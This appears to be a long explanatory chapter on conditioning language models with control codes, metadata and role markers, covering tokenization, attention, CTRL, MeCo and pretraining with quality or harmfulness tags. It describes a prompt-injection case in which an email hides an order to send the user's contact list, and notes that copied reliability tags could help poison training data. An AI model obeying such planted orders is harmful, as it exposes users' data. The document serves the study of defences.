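# Conditioning language models on control tokens and role markers

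## Tokens, embeddings and the ways to mark text for a language model

A language model takes a piece of text and computes, for every item in its vocabulary, the probability that this item comes next. Conditioning a language model means adding something to its input to shift those probabilities in a chosen direction. The addition may be a short code before a document that identifies its source, or a token that labels a passage as good or bad. In chat assistants, it is usually a role marker, which opens or closes a turn and identifies the speaker as the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. Developers want these marks to determine whose instructions an assistant follows. How well a mark can do that depends on how the model represents it internally.

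### From text to numbers

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list. Many of these lists come from byte-pair encoding, an old compression algorithm that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted to text in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle other words. The procedure starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair of symbols in a training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this a preset number of times. On a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", it learns "lo", then "low", and also an "er" that ends a word. It can then split "lower", which is not in the dictionary, into "low" and "er".

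Vocabularies have since grown. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088 tokens for the company's open-weight models, including some used only to lay out a conversation. These are reserved tokens, which are kept for structural use and which ordinary text should never produce.

The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a learned vector that it looks up in a table before its first layer. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and vectors of length $D$, the table $E$ has $V$ rows and $D$ columns, and token $x$ becomes the row $E[x]$. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer architecture that current language models build on, used a $D$ of 512. The lookup depends only on the token's identity, so a word in an instruction gets the same vector as the same word in a document to be translated. In *ASIDE*,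 Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) make this fact central to their argument for changing it.

A token's row of $E$ is the same at every position, so the model needs another way to represent word order. Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding a second vector of the same length, computed from sines and cosines of the token's position. Some later models, such as Llama 2, encode position during attention instead. An added vector can also encode other facts about a token, such as where it came from.

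### How attention mixes positions

So far each vector describes one token in isolation. Attention is the step that moves information between positions. At every position the model multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. The query of one position, multiplied with the key of another, gives a score for how relevant the other position is to this one, and the value is what the other position passes on. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole step is

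$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The division keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. Softmax raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and sum to one: scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The output at a position is the average of the values under those weights.

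Models that generate text also apply a mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity and so its weight to exactly zero. Without a mask, every token a position can attend to gets some weight, because any finite score gives a weight above zero.

The original transformer stacked six layers. Each layer ran eight such attention computations in parallel, then applied the same small network to every position. A last linear map and another softmax turn the final vector into a probability for each vocabulary item. The surrounding program picks an item, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so all the model's earlier output becomes part of its input.

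### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, developers adjust all of these matrices so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next, over an enormous body of text. For a text of $N$ tokens the quantity to reduce is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The result is a base model, which continues documents. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune it on example answers to requests, then train it on comparisons between better and worse answers. They often finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is adjusted according to the score each one receives.

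Post-training made up about 0.7% of the training tokens for Olmo 3, a model whose makers released its data and intermediate stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining on web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar material, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected material and another 50 or 100 billion of long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a total of 45 billion tokens for post-training. The 0.7% share fits the complaint in *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) that today's practice leaves control of the model to the final 1% of training tokens.

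The token count makes post-training look smaller than it is. The first 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 took roughly 56 days, about nine of which went to post-training because the developers had to repeat its stages with different settings. The boundary between post-training and earlier training is also not sharp, since the midtraining mix already contained some instruction data. Still, a chat model gets most of its training on roles late and from comparatively little text.

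### One stream for everything

An assistant's input combines a standing instruction from the company that runs it, the user's request, perhaps a web page or a file, and whatever the assistant has already written. The application joins these end to end, and a standard model receives them as one sequence, processing every token with the same tables and matrices. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, observe that attention treats each embedding "equally", using only meaning and order. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, make the same point by noting that the attention score between two tokens has no term for the source of either.

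After a few layers, a token's vector contains information from the surrounding text, which may include a role marker or a phrase such as "the email reads as follows". A model can therefore infer that a sentence belongs to a quotation, but it has to do so from the same text that someone with a stake in the result may have written.

Castillo and colleagues put this into a formula. Suppose the training text came from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. A model that sees only the preceding text has to judge from it which source it is reading. If it gives Reddit the probability $w$, its prediction for the next token $x$ is in effect

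$$p(x)=w\,p_{\text{Reddit}}(x)+(1-w)\,p_{\text{Wikipedia}}(x),$$

where the two predictions on the right are those it would make from the same text if it knew the source. The weight $w$ is a guess, and whoever writes the context controls it: a few sentences in the style of Reddit will tilt the prediction towards Reddit. If the model receives the source as an input, the guess drops out. Put "instruction" and "quoted material" in place of the two websites and the formula describes the trouble with roles.

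*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine language models that were then state of the art and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data. It also found that putting instructions in the system prompt and data in the user prompt did not separate the two.

### An email that contains an order

Suppose a user asks an assistant built into an email program to summarize a message from a supplier. The message moves a meeting to Thursday, but further down it also contains an instruction for any assistant processing it to send the user's contact list to the supplier. The assistant should mention the meeting, and perhaps the odd request, without sending the contact list.

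This is prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the model was only meant to read. Many authors call it indirect prompt injection and use "direct" for the case where the attacker types into the user's prompt. Zhang and colleagues write the indirect case as $P=\mathrm{Combine}(T, C, f(I))$, where $I$ is the user's request, $f(I)$ is the instruction the application makes from it, $C$ is the email, and $T$ is the template that holds $f(I)$ and $C$. The attacker controls only $C$, but $C$ becomes part of $P$, which is all that a standard model receives.

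NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and compares the flaw to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against relying on that comparison. Programmers can make a database engine enforce the distinction between commands and data, but a language model has no such distinction to enforce, since for it "there is only ever 'next token'". David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully stop prompt injection. His argument concerns models as developers build them now, and it is the strongest reason to ask whether a different kind of input would help.

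Researchers measure the problem by the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that get the model to do what the attacker wanted. If an assistant carries out the hidden order in 30 of 200 test emails, the rate is 15%. Wu and colleagues report the complement, "robust accuracy", which would be 85%.

Attack success rates depend on the definition of success, the model and the test. Zverev and colleagues count an attack as successful when the output violates the instruction, as each test set defines a violation. They allow answers of up to 1,024 tokens because judging safety from short answers tends to give wrong results. In their experiments, the same conventionally built models averaged 14.7% on one benchmark of injections into text and 45.6% on another. A rate of 15% therefore means little without the name of the test, and even less if the attacks were fixed in advance and a real attacker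 could adapt to the defence.

### Three places to put a mark

One way to mark text is for the application to insert extra tokens between pieces, such as one before the user's request, another before an included email, and another where the reply should start. Control codes, control tokens and role markers all work this way, and chat templates are fixed patterns of such insertions. The architecture doesn't change, but the sequence grows by a few positions, each with its own embedding. The added tokens affect later positions only to the extent that those positions attend to them. The email's tokens enter the first layer exactly as they would if the user had typed them.

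**A vector added to every token.** Here the application keeps a source label for each token, a record of where the token came from, and the model turns the label into a vector and adds it to the embedding. Wu and colleagues use four labels, for system, user, data and output. The cost is tiny: at the original transformer's width of 512, four such vectors would come to 2,048 numbers. The effect on attention is easy to write down. Let $e_i$ and $s_i$ be the embedding and the source vector at position $i$, and let $W$ stand for the query and key matrices multiplied together. Leaving aside position, normalisation and scaling, the first-layer score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

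$$(e_i+s_i)W(e_j+s_j)^{\top}=e_iWe_j^{\top}+e_iWs_j^{\top}+s_iWe_j^{\top}+s_iWs_j^{\top}.$$

A standard model has only the first term. The last term depends only on the two sources, not on the words, so training can teach the model to give email tokens less weight while it writes a reply, whatever the email contains. Zhang and colleagues also add a learned term of this kind directly to the attention scores. Zverev and colleagues intervene at the same point, but they rotate the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed angle instead of adding anything.

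A language model can receive control information through an input separate from its text. Vaswani and colleagues built their transformer for translation, with an encoder network for the source sentence and a decoder network for the translation. The decoder has an extra attention step, now usually called cross-attention, in which the queries come from the text in progress and the keys and values come from the encoder. Castillo and colleagues use this step for control. Their encoder receives a list of features that the next stretch of text should or should not have, from a vocabulary of 844 in their larger model, and it receives nothing from the text itself. The phone system made a similar change in the 1980s, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), when it began to send control commands on a different channel from the voices, after which whistling into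 the receiver had no effect.

For the email, the model's input would look like this, with $e(x)$ for the embedding of a token:

| Part of the input | Token in the stream | Vector added to every token | Separate input |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | user marker, then $e(x)$ | $e(x)+s_{\text{user}}$ | $e(x)$ |
| Email, with the order in it | marker for outside material, then $e(x)$ | $e(x)+s_{\text{data}}$ | $e(x)$ |
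| Reply so far | assistant marker, then $e(x)$ | $e(x)+s_{\text{output}}$ | $e(x)$ |
| Beside the text | nothing | one source label per token | features wanted and unwanted in the reply |

The right-hand column serves a somewhat different purpose from the other two. In Castillo and colleagues' design, the control input describes the text the model should produce. For instance, it can mark "summary" as wanted and "sending of personal data" as unwanted, if the vocabulary contains such features. It does not record who wrote each token. The designs can also be combined, as when Wu and colleagues add their source vectors to models that already have role markers in the stream.

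Wherever a mark is placed, the model has to learn what it means during training. A new marker's embedding or a new source vector starts as numbers with no settled meaning, and even a fixed rotation only distorts the input for a model that wasn't trained with it. The model comes to rely on a mark when the mark helps it predict the training text.

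## Control codes and metadata placed before training text

Most text in a training corpus comes with metadata, such as a web page's address, a product review's star rating, or the name of the forum where a post appeared. Developers usually discard this metadata before pretraining. If they put it before the text instead, the model can use it to predict what follows. A user can later type the same metadata as a control code to get text of that kind.

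Researchers first used control tokens in machine translation. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) marked source sentences to choose between polite and familiar forms of address in German. Johnson and colleagues at Google (2017) trained one system for many languages by adding a token for the target language to each source sentence. Ficler and Goldberg (2017) conditioned a language model on properties of film reviews such as sentiment and length. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a general language model with 1.63 billion parameters, which they described as the largest publicly released at the time.

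### A training sequence in CTRL

The Salesforce team collected 180 GB of text and kept 140 GB after filtering. The text came from Wikipedia in four languages, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, news, translated parliamentary records, trivia questions, 45 Reddit forums and a large set of web pages. Each source got a code, usually an ordinary word. "Books" stands for Project Gutenberg, "Legal" for Reddit's legal advice forum, and "Horror" for a forum of scary stories. Nobody had to label the text by hand, because its source determined its code.

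A five-star Amazon review enters the stream of training text with a secondary code, "Rating: 5.0", in front of it. The program then cuts the stream into pieces of fixed length, 256 tokens for one version of the model and 512 for another, and puts "Reviews", the code for the text's source, at the front of every piece. If the review runs into a second piece, that piece also starts with "Reviews" but lacks the rating, because the program repeats only the code for the source.

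The code $c$ is in the context for every prediction, so the model learns

$$p(x\mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},c).$$

The network is an ordinary transformer. It learns to use the control code because text after "Reviews" differs from text after "Horror", and attending to the code improves its predictions of both.

The user gives CTRL a control code and, optionally, the first few words of the text. Given the code "Horror" and the words "A knife", CTRL wrote a scene with a scream and a weeping spider. With the code "Reviews", it continued the same words as "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well", followed by a rating of 4.0. For the prompt "My neighbor is", the code "Relationships" led to a complaint about a jerk, and "Legal" led to a threatened lawsuit.

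Keskar and colleagues used the full address of each web page as a code, which allows finer control. They invented a CNN address for a story about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the date in it. With 2018 the model wrote about Trump and May, with 2014 about Obama and Cameron, and with September 2007 about Bush and Blair, although Blair had left office that June. A code makes some text more likely, but the names that appear together most often in the training text can be wrong for the date.

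All of this evidence is sample outputs. *CTRL* does not report how often a code takes effect, or how often it fails when the prompt suggests a different source.

### Asking which source a text resembles

The same model can run in reverse. Given a text $x$, Bayes' rule turns the probability of the text under each code into a probability for each code:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid c)\,p(c)}{\sum_{c'}p(x\mid c')\,p(c')}.$$

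Suppose a sentence has a probability of 2 in a billion under "Legal" and 0.5 in a billion under "Books". If both codes were equally likely beforehand, the probability of "Legal" given the sentence is 2/2.5, or 80%. Keskar and colleagues first set the prior $p(c)$ to each source's share of the training data, but this favoured large sources too heavily, so they gave every source the same prior.

Some results are unsurprising. A sentence about a landlord suing over unpaid rent matches the legal advice forum most closely, followed by personal finance. Other results change with small edits to the text. "Global warming is a lie" with a full stop most closely matches a forum for unpopular opinions, then one for conspiracies. Without the full stop, the top match is a forum that explains things in simple terms. The team warns that the ranking measures resemblance and does not indicate whether a statement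 is true.

### Where the context gets its influence

A model without codes makes the same estimate of the source implicitly, at every token. The formula for Wikipedia and Reddit that Castillo and colleagues use as a simplified picture of metadata conditioning follows from two steps of probability theory. Let $f$ be the source, $h$ the text so far and $x$ the next token. Every text has exactly one source, so the probability of the next token is the sum of its joint probabilities with each possible source. The definition of conditional probability then splits each joint probability in two:

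$$p(x\mid h)=\sum_f p(x,f\mid h)=\sum_f p(f\mid h)\,p(x\mid f,h).$$

The factor $p(f\mid h)$ is the belief about the source. With $h_i$ for the $i$-th token of the text so far, Bayes' rule gives it the same form as in CTRL's reverse use:

$$p(f\mid h)\propto p(f)\prod_{i}p(h_i\mid f,h_1,\dots,h_{i-1}).$$

Each new token therefore multiplies the odds between two sources by the ratio of its probabilities under them. Suppose Reddit and Wikipedia start out equally likely. If the next word is "awesome", with a probability of 0.04 on Reddit and 0.001 on Wikipedia, the odds become 40:1 in favor of Reddit. Smaller ratios also compound quickly. Four tokens that are each three times as probable on Reddit as on Wikipedia move the odds from 1:1 to $3^4$, or 81:1.

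| Text so far | Belief in Reddit | "awesome", no code | "awesome", Wikipedia code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing distinctive | 0.50 | 0.0205 | 0.001 |
| One Reddit-like token | 0.75 | 0.0303 | 0.001 |
| Four Reddit-like tokens | 0.988 | 0.0395 | 0.001 |
| Four Wikipedia-like tokens | 0.012 | 0.0015 | 0.001 |

Without a code, the probability of "awesome" changes by a factor of about 27 between the last two rows. The prediction for each source stays the same, so the change comes entirely from the belief about the source. The Wikipedia code specifies the source, so the sum reduces to its Wikipedia term.

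The table overstates the code's effect because it holds each source's prediction fixed, when $p(x\mid f,h)$ also depends on the text so far. Some Wikipedia articles quote forum posts, for example, and a good model of Wikipedia has to continue those quotations in the style of a forum post. Supplying a code keeps the context from changing which source the model infers, but the context can still change the prediction for that source.

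The identity is exact for true probabilities, but a network has to learn its version from examples. In those examples the code always matches the text, because both came from the same file, so training includes hardly any examples of what should happen when they disagree. Keskar and colleagues tried one such case, a French opening under the code for Reddit's politics forum, where they had found no French text. The model continued in French and wrote about American immigration policy, so the prompt determined the language and the code determined the subject. That compromise is sensible in a text generator, but it would be a failure in a system where the label is supposed to overrule the text.

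### Web addresses as a way to save training data

For some years after CTRL, control codes were mainly used to steer a model's output. Interest in them revived when Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) reported in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that they also make pretraining more efficient. Their method, MeCo, puts the site's address before each document for the first 90% of training. The loss covers only the document, because early trials that included the address in the loss gave slightly worse results. In the last 10%, called the cooldown, the model trains on documents alone, and the learning rate schedule continues unchanged.

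The main experiment trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text. On ten question-answering and reasoning tests, the ordinary model averaged 55.7 and the MeCo model 56.7. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo matched it with a third less data. Using a classifier to choose better documents, the usual way to save data, gave an average of 56.0.

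The advantage was 0.2 points at 600 million parameters and 0.6 points at 3 and 8 billion, though the largest model trained on only 80 billion tokens. On two other web corpora, the 1.6-billion-parameter model gained 1.1 and 0.8 points. The advantage was positive in all of these comparisons, which is the best evidence for the effect.

The main model gained 10.0 points in total over the ten tests, but 8.5 of them came from OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, and it did worse on three others. The team trained one model per setting. To estimate the noise, they ran the last tenth of the baseline's training three times, on different data each time, and found a standard deviation of 0.1 in the average score. Those runs shared the first 90% of their training, so separate runs probably differ by more.

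Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, the same string for all pages of one site, and the average stayed at 56.7. The gain therefore doesn't depend on what the words in the address mean. It is enough to mark which documents belong together. Coarser groups helped less, with an average of 56.2 when only the ending of the address, such as "org" or "com", was used. Short topic descriptions written by another model did about as well as addresses (56.6), but producing them took as much computing as the pretraining itself. The team suggests that addresses may help, even though the model ends up without them, because it learns to favour useful sources or forms better-organised representations, but does not claim to have tested either explanation.

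### Which metadata helps, and where to put it

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tried to repeat these results and only partly succeeded. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They put the metadata between two new control tokens and left it empty for a random 10% of documents throughout training, instead of removing it at the end. Full web addresses raised the average on nine tests from 46.7 to 47.8, and the model reached the baseline's final score after 60 billion tokens. Using quality scores from 3 to 5 as metadata gave no gain, and neither did using 576 combinations of topic and format. Their run of MeCo scored 46.7, the same as with no metadata. They suggest that differences in data, model and test software may explain this.

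The gain from addresses also depended on prompt length. It appeared when each test question followed five worked examples, but without examples the scores were nearly the same, at 46.9 and 46.7.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found the same pattern in artificial languages, where the researchers wrote the grammars and so knew the hidden properties of every text. Training with metadata improved results on tasks with long prompts but not on tasks with short ones. One explanation, based on the mixture identity, is that a model that usually receives the source gets less practice at inferring it from the text, and only a long prompt contains enough clues to make up for that.

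Labels that save no data can still steer. Fan and colleagues computed the scores for the next token twice, once with the label and once without, and exaggerated the difference:

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{without}}+\gamma\,(\ell_{\text{with}}-\ell_{\text{without}}).$$

With $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary conditioning. With $\gamma=1.5$, the value they used, a token whose score rises from 2 to 3 when the label is present gets a final score of 3.5. Topic and format labels worked well for this purpose, and they are easier for a person to read and choose than web addresses. The method requires a second prediction for every token, and its output probabilities no longer reflect what the model learned from its data.

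Six months later, in *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), the group revised its finding that only URLs speed up training. They kept the set-up but made the other labels finer. They multiplied the raw quality score by ten before cutting off the decimals, and had a language model describe topic and format in free text. They also tried putting each label after the document. The averages are below, against the same baseline of 46.7.

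| Metadata | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, rounded | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, fine | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 types | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Only fine-grained labels help when placed before the text. This agrees with MeCo's results for random strings and address endings, in that a label helps more when it puts a document in a smaller group. Combining the address with the fine-grained quality score sped up early training but gave no lasting advantage over training without metadata.

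A label placed after the text cannot condition the document, because the attention mask prevents earlier tokens from attending to it. Here the researchers included the label in the loss, so the model also had to predict a page's topic or quality after reading it. This saved some data too, reaching the baseline's score after 80 billion tokens in the best cases, but it doesn't produce a code that a user could set before generation.

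Fan and colleagues found that much of the model's attention within a web address fell on the opening characters that all web addresses share, yet training with only those characters gave no benefit over the baseline. The first tokens of a sequence often receive attention that isn't needed elsewhere, so heavy attention to a marker doesn't prove that the marker has any effect.

### Metadata in a large model

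The experiments so far stop at 8 billion parameters. The StepFun Team's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) documents the practice in a model of 196 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active for any one token. Each training example starts with a readable string $M$ that gives the type of content, the language, the domain and the source. At first the model trained on the string as well as on the text $x$ after it. The loss is then a sum of two parts:

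$$-\log p(M,x)=-\log p(M)-\log p(x\mid M).$$

A model trained to predict the metadata learns how common each kind of document is, which doesn't help a user who always supplies the label. After about 3.8 trillion of roughly 17.6 trillion pretraining tokens, the developers masked the loss on the metadata string but kept the string in the context. They assumed that the model had by then learned to use the metadata, so all further training could go into the text.

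The StepFun Team cites earlier work for the benefit of metadata and reports no comparison with a run that lacked it. The case therefore shows that a developer thought the method worth using at this scale, but not how much it helps. *MAPLE* (2026) is a somewhat better test of conditioning itself. It used metadata to make models of 1 and 3 billion parameters sensitive to region. The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on the text alone, so a model could not score well by memorising labels. Models given the full metadata in both training and testing had the lowest perplexity on test text from their own continent. The larger model kept its advantage over a control without metadata.

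### Random tags that come to signal reliable text

These codes all affect how a model predicts the current text, but a tag can also affect how much the model learns from a text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) attached random strings to passages in an artificial fine-tuning dataset to indicate whether each passage was useful. When they fine-tuned the model further on new passages, it made more use of those with the string that had marked useful passages.

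For example, suppose one nonsense string has always come before statements that help answer later questions, and another before statements that don't. The model then reads two new statements, one after each string. Training shifts the model more toward the statement after the first string, so the tag has changed the effect of training itself. This is surprising because nothing in the new data shows which statement is worth remembering. The researchers found this effect in pretrained models, in models trained from scratch and in an image task. It was stronger with larger models and smaller training batches.

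Gao and colleagues describe a related experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who mixed invented biographies with unrelated text. Putting a special token in front of the biographies helped the model remember them, and the two researchers compared the token to the web address of a good source. Both experiments used artificial data, so the size of the effect on real pretraining text is unknown. If the effect does carry over, someone who can place text in a future training set could copy the marks of a reliable source to make the model learn that text more readily.

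### Whether to remove the codes at the end of training

A person who types a question into a finished model doesn't include a web address. Gao and colleagues measured how this affects a model that had an address before every training document. Tested without addresses, it averaged 50.3, which is 5.4 points below ordinary pretraining. On one test of common-sense questions, its score fell from 64.8 to 37.2. The cooldown on documents without addresses eliminated this drop and kept the gain over ordinary pretraining. Extending the cooldown from 10% to 20% of training made little difference (56.8), and 30% was slightly worse (56.2).

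The codes still worked after the cooldown. On the common-sense questions, this time without worked examples, the model scored 60.9 with a trivia site's address in front, 54.7 with no address, and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Starting from Wikipedia's address also made toxic output several times rarer than in an ordinary model without the address. Invented addresses also helped if they sounded like quiz sites.

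The argument for keeping the codes comes from the mixture identity. Documents without codes train the model to estimate the source from the text, an estimate the code should replace. This training plausibly weakens the model's reliance on the code, and the tests of MeCo can't rule this out because the toxicity samples began with only the address and the quiz questions didn't imitate another source. A proper test would put a Wikipedia code before a page of abusive forum posts and compare models trained with and without the cooldown.

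A middle course is to leave the metadata out of a random tenth of documents from the start, so that every intermediate version of the model works with or without a code. In the MeCo experiments, this mixture scored 56.4 against 56.7 for the cooldown, with one run each. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the mixture showed a gain and the cooldown didn't. The model clearly needs some unlabelled documents if people will use it without labels, but whether those documents come last seems to matter much less.

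The main reason to train a model to work without control codes is that the right code may be unknown when the model is used. For example, nobody knows which web address to put before a question given to a model that continues web pages. This reason doesn't apply to chat assistants, because the application that assembles their input can always label which text came from the user and which came from a retrieved email.

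## Quality labels learned during pretraining

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses conditional training, as in CTRL, but with labels that describe quality instead of source. A document's web address identifies its source, but a program has to judge whether the text insults someone or contains a stranger's phone number. Korbak, Shi and colleagues had programs judge a whole pretraining corpus and added the resulting labels to the text.

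### From a score to a token

A scorer gives every sentence a number, which is higher for better text. Sentences that score at least a threshold $t$ get the good control token in front of them, and the rest get the bad one. For offensive language, the scorer was Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments, and the score was the negative of its estimated probability that the sentence is toxic. A sentence got the good token only if that probability was below about 0.06%.

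Let a document consist of sentences $x^1,\dots,x^n$ with control tokens $c^1,\dots,c^n$. Training maximises the log probability of the whole labelled sequence, which has two parts for each sentence:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log p(c^i\mid c^{<i},x^{<i})+\log p(x^i\mid c^{\le i},x^{<i})\Big].$$

Here $<i$ stands for everything before the $i$-th sentence. The right-hand part trains the model to write a sentence that fits its label. The left-hand part trains it to predict the label before seeing the sentence, so the trained model can also predict when the next sentence will be bad.

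To generate text, the program starts with the good token and sets the probability of the bad token to zero. As with the Wikipedia code in the mixture identity, this leaves only the prediction for text labelled good, even when the context makes the bad label likely.

Labelling each sentence worked much better than labelling whole documents. The team also left the token off a random 1% of sentences, which slightly improved the model's predictions of ordinary text and barely increased unwanted content.

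### Five objectives compared

Korbak and colleagues trained models that were small even for 2023, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens of text. They set three tasks: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal data such as names and email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the official style guide. They compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining and with four other ways to use the same scores. The last column below gives the average score of the models from the offensive-language task on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after further training on each test.

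| Objective | Treatment of text that scores badly | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | Learns it like any other text | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | Learns it after the bad token | 71.4 |
| Filtering | Drops the document and repeats the remaining ones | 71.0 |
| Unlikelihood | Makes each of its tokens less probable | 68.8 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight, relative to an expected score | 66.0 |
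| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight | 58.2 |

Conditional training cut the average toxicity of samples from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale where 1 means certainly toxic. The two weighting methods had little effect on toxicity. One of them, reward-weighted regression, multiplies a sentence's contribution to training by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the negative of the sentence's toxicity score. The team set $\beta=1$ for toxicity, so a certainly toxic sentence still gets a weight of 0.37, against 1 for a clean one. This may be why the method had so little effect.

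The team also measured how far each model's predictions were from GPT-3's, as a rough check on general ability. On all three tasks, no other objective beat conditional training on both this distance and the amount of unwanted content. But filtering produced fewer style errors in code and scored better on a test of whether the generated programs work.

To attack the models, the team had another language model write prompts likely to produce bad text, then build on the most effective ones for ten rounds. On toxicity and personal data, models trained conditionally scored up to ten times lower than those pretrained the ordinary way. Replies to each model's most effective prompt had an average toxicity of 0.96 for the ordinary model and 0.16 for the conditional one. Scores were still rising after ten rounds for every training objective. Unlikelihood training was the most resistant to attack on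 toxicity but the least resistant on personal data.

In these attacks, the good token came before the hostile prompt, so it was followed by offensive text. In training, this happened only when the scorer made a mistake. The token might have worked better if it had been placed between the prompt and the reply.

Labels also worked better the earlier they were introduced. On personal data, the final score was 0.0013 with labels from the start of training, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. Part of this gap arises because a model that has already begun training needs new embeddings for the two label tokens. Performance dipped for the first 100 million training tokens after the labels were introduced, which is about a third of the shortest run.

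Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), cites good results on toxicity from Google's PaLM 2, whose developers added control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. Later researchers used tags throughout the pretraining of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and added labels at later stages of training to models with 14 billion and 120 billion parameters. None of them repeated the comparison of objectives, so the ranking in the table still comes from models the size of the smallest GPT-2.

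### Harmfulness tags in Safety Pretraining

The 1.7-billion-parameter model comes from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which combined tags with heavy rewriting of the data. The team rated web text for harm from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote text rated 1 to 3 in an educational style that explains the risks. The team turned text rated 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and then into moral lessons. They also inserted a harmfulness tag at a random 5% of positions in passages that the raters flagged as unsafe.

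A tag in the middle of a passage can't condition the words before it, but the model learns to predict the tag wherever text turns harmful. The team's Safe Beam Search uses these predictions to filter several candidate continuations during generation. At each step, it computes the probability that the next token after each candidate is the tag, discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities, and keeps the most probable continuations from the rest.

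The main test measured the attack success rate on harmful requests after the models were fine-tuned for safety and then on school mathematics. It included the mathematics stage because even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 for harm | 43.8% |
| Rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
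| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Full recipe, with harmfulness tags | 8.4% |

The drop from 20.0% to 8.4% comes closest to measuring the effect of the tag alone, though it may include the effect of the search. Maini and colleagues also compared early and late tags, and got about 8% with tags in pretraining and about 30% with tags only in fine-tuning. They conclude that tags have to come early. But the model with late tags had standard pretraining, so it seems to have lacked the rewritten data as well. If so, the comparison mixes two changes. Pretraining a model with tags on otherwise raw web text would separate the effect of the tags from that of the rewritten data.

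### Labelling text or deleting it

Deleting bad text is simpler than labelling it, but Korbak and colleagues object that filtering also removes useful text, and that a model with less varied training may be less robust. The second row of the table above supports them, since the model trained on only the cleanest text was easier to misuse than the one trained on everything.

Older evidence supports the same conclusion, but weakly. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre and colleagues (2023) removed the most toxic 9% of a large corpus. This reduced toxic generation by about 18% and the ability to identify toxicity by only about 1%, which gives little reason to keep the text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) provides stronger evidence for keeping it. As the share of toxic text in pretraining rose, the models' internal representation of toxicity became less entangled with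 other features. These models started out more toxic, but standard methods removed the toxicity more easily. Too much toxic text seemed to reverse this benefit.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports very different results for deletion. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They used a classifier to find individual medical tokens, excluded these tokens from the loss and, in one version, also replaced them with a placeholder. With replacement, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. With whole documents deleted, the equivalent was about 30 times less compute. Both factors grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on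 other subjects.

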